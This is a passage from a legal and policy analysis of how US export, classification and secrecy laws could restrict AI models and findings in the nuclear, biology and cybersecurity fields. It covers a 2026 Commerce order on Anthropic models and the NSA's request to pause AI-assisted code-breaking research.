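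Commerce might have had a better case for controlling individual answers. Rozenshtein thinks that an answer explaining how to develop a controlled cyber tool could itself count as technology, much as Part 810 might cover advice on a reactor. Just Security adds that models can probably also produce technical data on weapons that the State Department controls. But it says both departments designed their rules for separate transfers between known parties. A model, however, gives unlimited answers to people who may not be identifiable.

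Commerce withdrew the order before any court had settled these questions. In a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), it told Anthropic that the company no longer needed a licence for either model. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable was aligned with US interests.

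An order like this would be much less effective against an open-weight model, even though weights fit export law better than access to a hosted model does, since they are the technology itself. Commerce could not recall copies that people had already downloaded, and its rules exclude published software. An order sent before the upload would raise the unsettled question of whether the government can require permission to publish. Lawfare reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order and promoted it as free of such borders. Z.ai must have trained the model beforehand, so the order could have affected only the timing and marketing of the release. But customers who feared another shutdown now had an alternative that the US government could not shut down.

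### The dispute over code-breaking

Cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption, is a better test of the government's power over knowledge. While testing unreleased models in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in part of the encryption that internet users rely on. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat and do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

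Anthropic and OpenAI told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, about the findings. The NSA reportedly asked them to pause this research. The companies say in their statement that they have restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and begun strengthening their models' protections against helping with new attacks. They do not announce a pause. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

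Reuters' anonymous sources describe a more complete halt. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), which carries the Reuters report, cites them as saying that Anthropic had held back since October, Google's cryptography research came to a near standstill in November, and OpenAI had also paused. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. In their joint statement, the two companies neither confirm nor deny a pause.

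The NSA is also considering lasting rules. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see important code-breaking results first, and companies would limit what their customers can do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. As can happen under nuclear law, the government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and bar them from seeing it.

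It is hard to find a law that would let the NSA impose all of this. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs ordinary classification, lets officials classify information about cryptology, but only if it is "owned by, produced by or for, or ... under the control of" the government. A weakness that a company finds with its own model, staff and money does not meet that condition, though one found under a government contract might. The order also tells contractors and grantees to protect information that they think needs classification and send it to the right agency, which has 30 days to decide, but the information must still meet the same condition.

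The government can classify the NSA's own analysis of what the companies reported, and it can bind people who have agreed to keep secrets in return for a clearance. A clearance requirement would be so useful to the agency partly because it would give private researchers a personal duty of secrecy. The President could rewrite the order to cover private discoveries, but punishing a company that ignored it would still require an act of Congress.

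Section 798 of the federal criminal code might help the government. It forbids anyone to publish classified information about the codes of the United States or a foreign government, with a maximum of ten years in prison. It defines classified information as anything an agency has specifically designated for restricted circulation on national security grounds, and doesn't mention who owns it. Federal agencies use much of the same encryption as everyone else, so a prosecutor could argue that a general weakness in that encryption concerns a government code. The company could answer that agencies may designate only what the executive order allows, which brings back the ownership condition. No court appears to have applied this law to a private mathematical discovery. It is the closest thing to Restricted Data in either field, but the information would become secret when an official designated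 it, not when someone discovered it.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 clearly covers private work, but only inventions in patent applications. If a defence agency objects to publication, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret, normally for a year at a time. An inventor who breaks the order can be imprisoned for two years. In 1978 the NSA had such an order placed on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but gave way after he and his university protested. According to export guidance from the University of Mississippi, information under a secrecy order also counts as controlled technical data on defence articles. AI companies can easily avoid these orders by not applying for patents. They would have little reason to apply anyway, since a mathematical weakness cannot be patented.

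Export law gives the government its strongest control. The Commerce Department controls systems for defeating encryption and the unpublished technology to develop them, so a company may need a licence before it shares a new attack with foreign staff. It would not need one to let American employees continue the research. Publishing the technology would take it outside the rules, unless the government found a way to forbid publication first.

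The companies had other reasons to cooperate. VandeHei reports that the NSA reviews unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Anthropic had also seen in June how quickly the government could shut down a product. Some executives agree with the NSA. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that it was right for the government to decide who sees such work and when. We can therefore infer little from the pause about what a court would let the government impose on a company that refused.

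Secrecy can also be useful in cryptography for a limited time, because users can replace weak encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. Reuters' sources mention estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. If Anthropic's findings date from October at the latest, a Chinese laboratory could repeat them by January, before many systems had changed. This is a rough calculation, because the delay for a particular discovery may differ from the general gap between models. But it suggests that hiding the findings can delay others by some months, and that users would still need to replace their encryption. Hiding the findings also cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded to decrypt later.

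In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption programs, but it eventually largely gave up, partly because foreigners could write their own. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's new effort would fail for the same reason, since nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". He is probably right in the long run, but a discovery that takes an advanced model and a lot of computing power is easier to contain for a while than a program that one student can write.

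### One request in three fields

Suppose an American developer without federal funding collects published specialist papers, fine-tunes an open-weight model on them and plans to post the adapter on a public website. In the nuclear version, the papers cover uranium enrichment; in the biological version, how viruses spread; and in the cybersecurity version, flaws in widely used software, including its encryption.

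| Field | Who may object | On what authority | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Department of Energy and the Attorney General | Restricted Data provisions and a court order | Before or after the upload, even if every paper is public |
| Nuclear | Department of Energy | Part 810 | Before the upload, if the adapter contains unpublished technology |
| Biology | A federal funding agency | Grant conditions | Only if the developer takes federal money |
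| Biology | Commerce Department | Export rules on pathogen technology | Before sharing unpublished technology with foreigners |
| Biology | Federal prosecutors | The 1999 law on weapons instructions | After distribution, if they can prove intent or knowledge |
| Cybersecurity | Commerce Department | Export rules on intrusion and code-breaking, or a letter to the developer | Before sharing unpublished technology; a letter about open weights is untested |
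| Cybersecurity | Federal prosecutors | Computer-crime law | After an attack in which the developer took part |
| Cybersecurity | NSA | A request, with no clear power over private research | At any time, if it learns of the project |

The nuclear case is the only one in which officials could ask a court to stop the upload because of what public papers reveal when a model combines them. They would still face the objections described earlier, including the First Amendment and the lack of a decision by the Energy Secretary. In biology and cybersecurity, a developer who used only published papers would probably not hear from any official. A private company might object instead, since the base model's developer may forbid certain uses in its licence and a website may refuse to host the adapter.

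Changing one fact can change the answer. A university that makes the virus adapter with a federal grant must meet the funder's conditions, although a rule about experiments on living pathogens may not cover a computer model. If a software company contributes unpublished attack tools and a foreign partner helps with the training, Commerce's rules apply before anyone posts anything. If a government contractor finds a new weakness in a cipher while testing the adapter under its contract, officials can classify the finding.

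The law's strictness doesn't closely follow how useful the information is, since the strictest information law covers nuclear engineering, the field with the strongest material barrier. Someone with an enrichment adapter would still need a centrifuge plant, while someone with a cyber adapter could use some of what it teaches on an ordinary computer. Biology falls in between. Pathogens exist in nature and reproduce, so a group could work in a small laboratory, but its members would still need practical skill and either a sample or the means to make one.

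### Should other fields copy the nuclear model?

Mark and Scher present the case for extending classification to AI research. They worry that a company or a hostile group could use published methods to build dangerous systems even if the government controlled the release of finished models. They would therefore pair classification with an approval system for models, drawing on how the United States licenses aircraft, medicines and reactors. They compare AI chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science, and suggest that AI researchers may need to hold back results, as fission physicists did in 1940.

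They have a point about methods, since a paper can spread a technique that makes training much cheaper even if no one releases a model. But their evidence that nuclear secrecy worked is weak. They observe that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely publicised reports of anyone else having them, and they accept that secrecy may have contributed only indirectly. The scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium explains these facts at least as well.

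Free speech would be the main legal obstacle, as Mark and Scher acknowledge. The First Amendment protects academic research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. To stop publication, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. A general improvement in training would rarely meet that test, because someone else would have to build a system with it and then misuse it or lose control of it. A working attack on the encryption that banks use would come much closer, as would new, detailed instructions for making a dangerous virus more contagious. Secrecy would therefore be easier to justify for particular findings than for a whole subject.

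Congress would also have to pass a law, and an agency would have to write rules and keep them up to date. Mark and Scher warn that normal administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. To decide what to classify, the agency would need enough experts to tell which of thousands of new results are dangerous, and the people best able to judge mostly work for the companies and universities under review. Classifying too much would prevent researchers from finding ways to make models safer, and moving slowly would let papers become public before the agency could classify them.

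The nuclear system began under far more favourable conditions. When Congress passed the 1946 Act, the government already controlled the laboratories, the plants and nearly all the detailed knowledge, and most of the people who had that knowledge had worked under wartime secrecy. The Act then gave the government ownership of fissile material. After that, the government mostly had to protect existing secrets. In biology, universities and companies in many countries produced the knowledge and often put it in public databases, so no government had comparable control. Software developed in much the same way. The NSA once had a large lead in cryptography, but it began to lose control in the 1970s, when academics published powerful new methods of encryption.

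AI has a material bottleneck of sorts, since training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of chips, which governments can count and restrict the sale of. But fine-tuning an open-weight model takes very few chips, and copying a finished adapter takes none.

The lack of a material barrier can also be an argument for secrecy. If anyone with a computer can use a piece of knowledge, keeping it secret may be the only protection. That argument is sound where secrecy can work, which requires the information to be new, specific and known to few people. Unpublished measurements of what makes a virus more contagious may qualify, as may a newly found weakness in an encryption method until users have replaced the method. Most textbooks, published papers and downloadable models don't meet these conditions.

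Access rules for those few cases would not need a born-secret doctrine. Funders could require biologists to store certain new data under controlled access, as under the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels. A law on encryption could allow short delays in publication, with an expiry date and a right to go to court. It could also require a written, publicly announced decision, as the Energy Department's rule does for privately generated information. Anthropic got a private letter in June that did not explain the government's concern in detail, and the NSA made its request on cryptography without public notice. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process before the government restricts another model, and Anthropic has asked for much the same.
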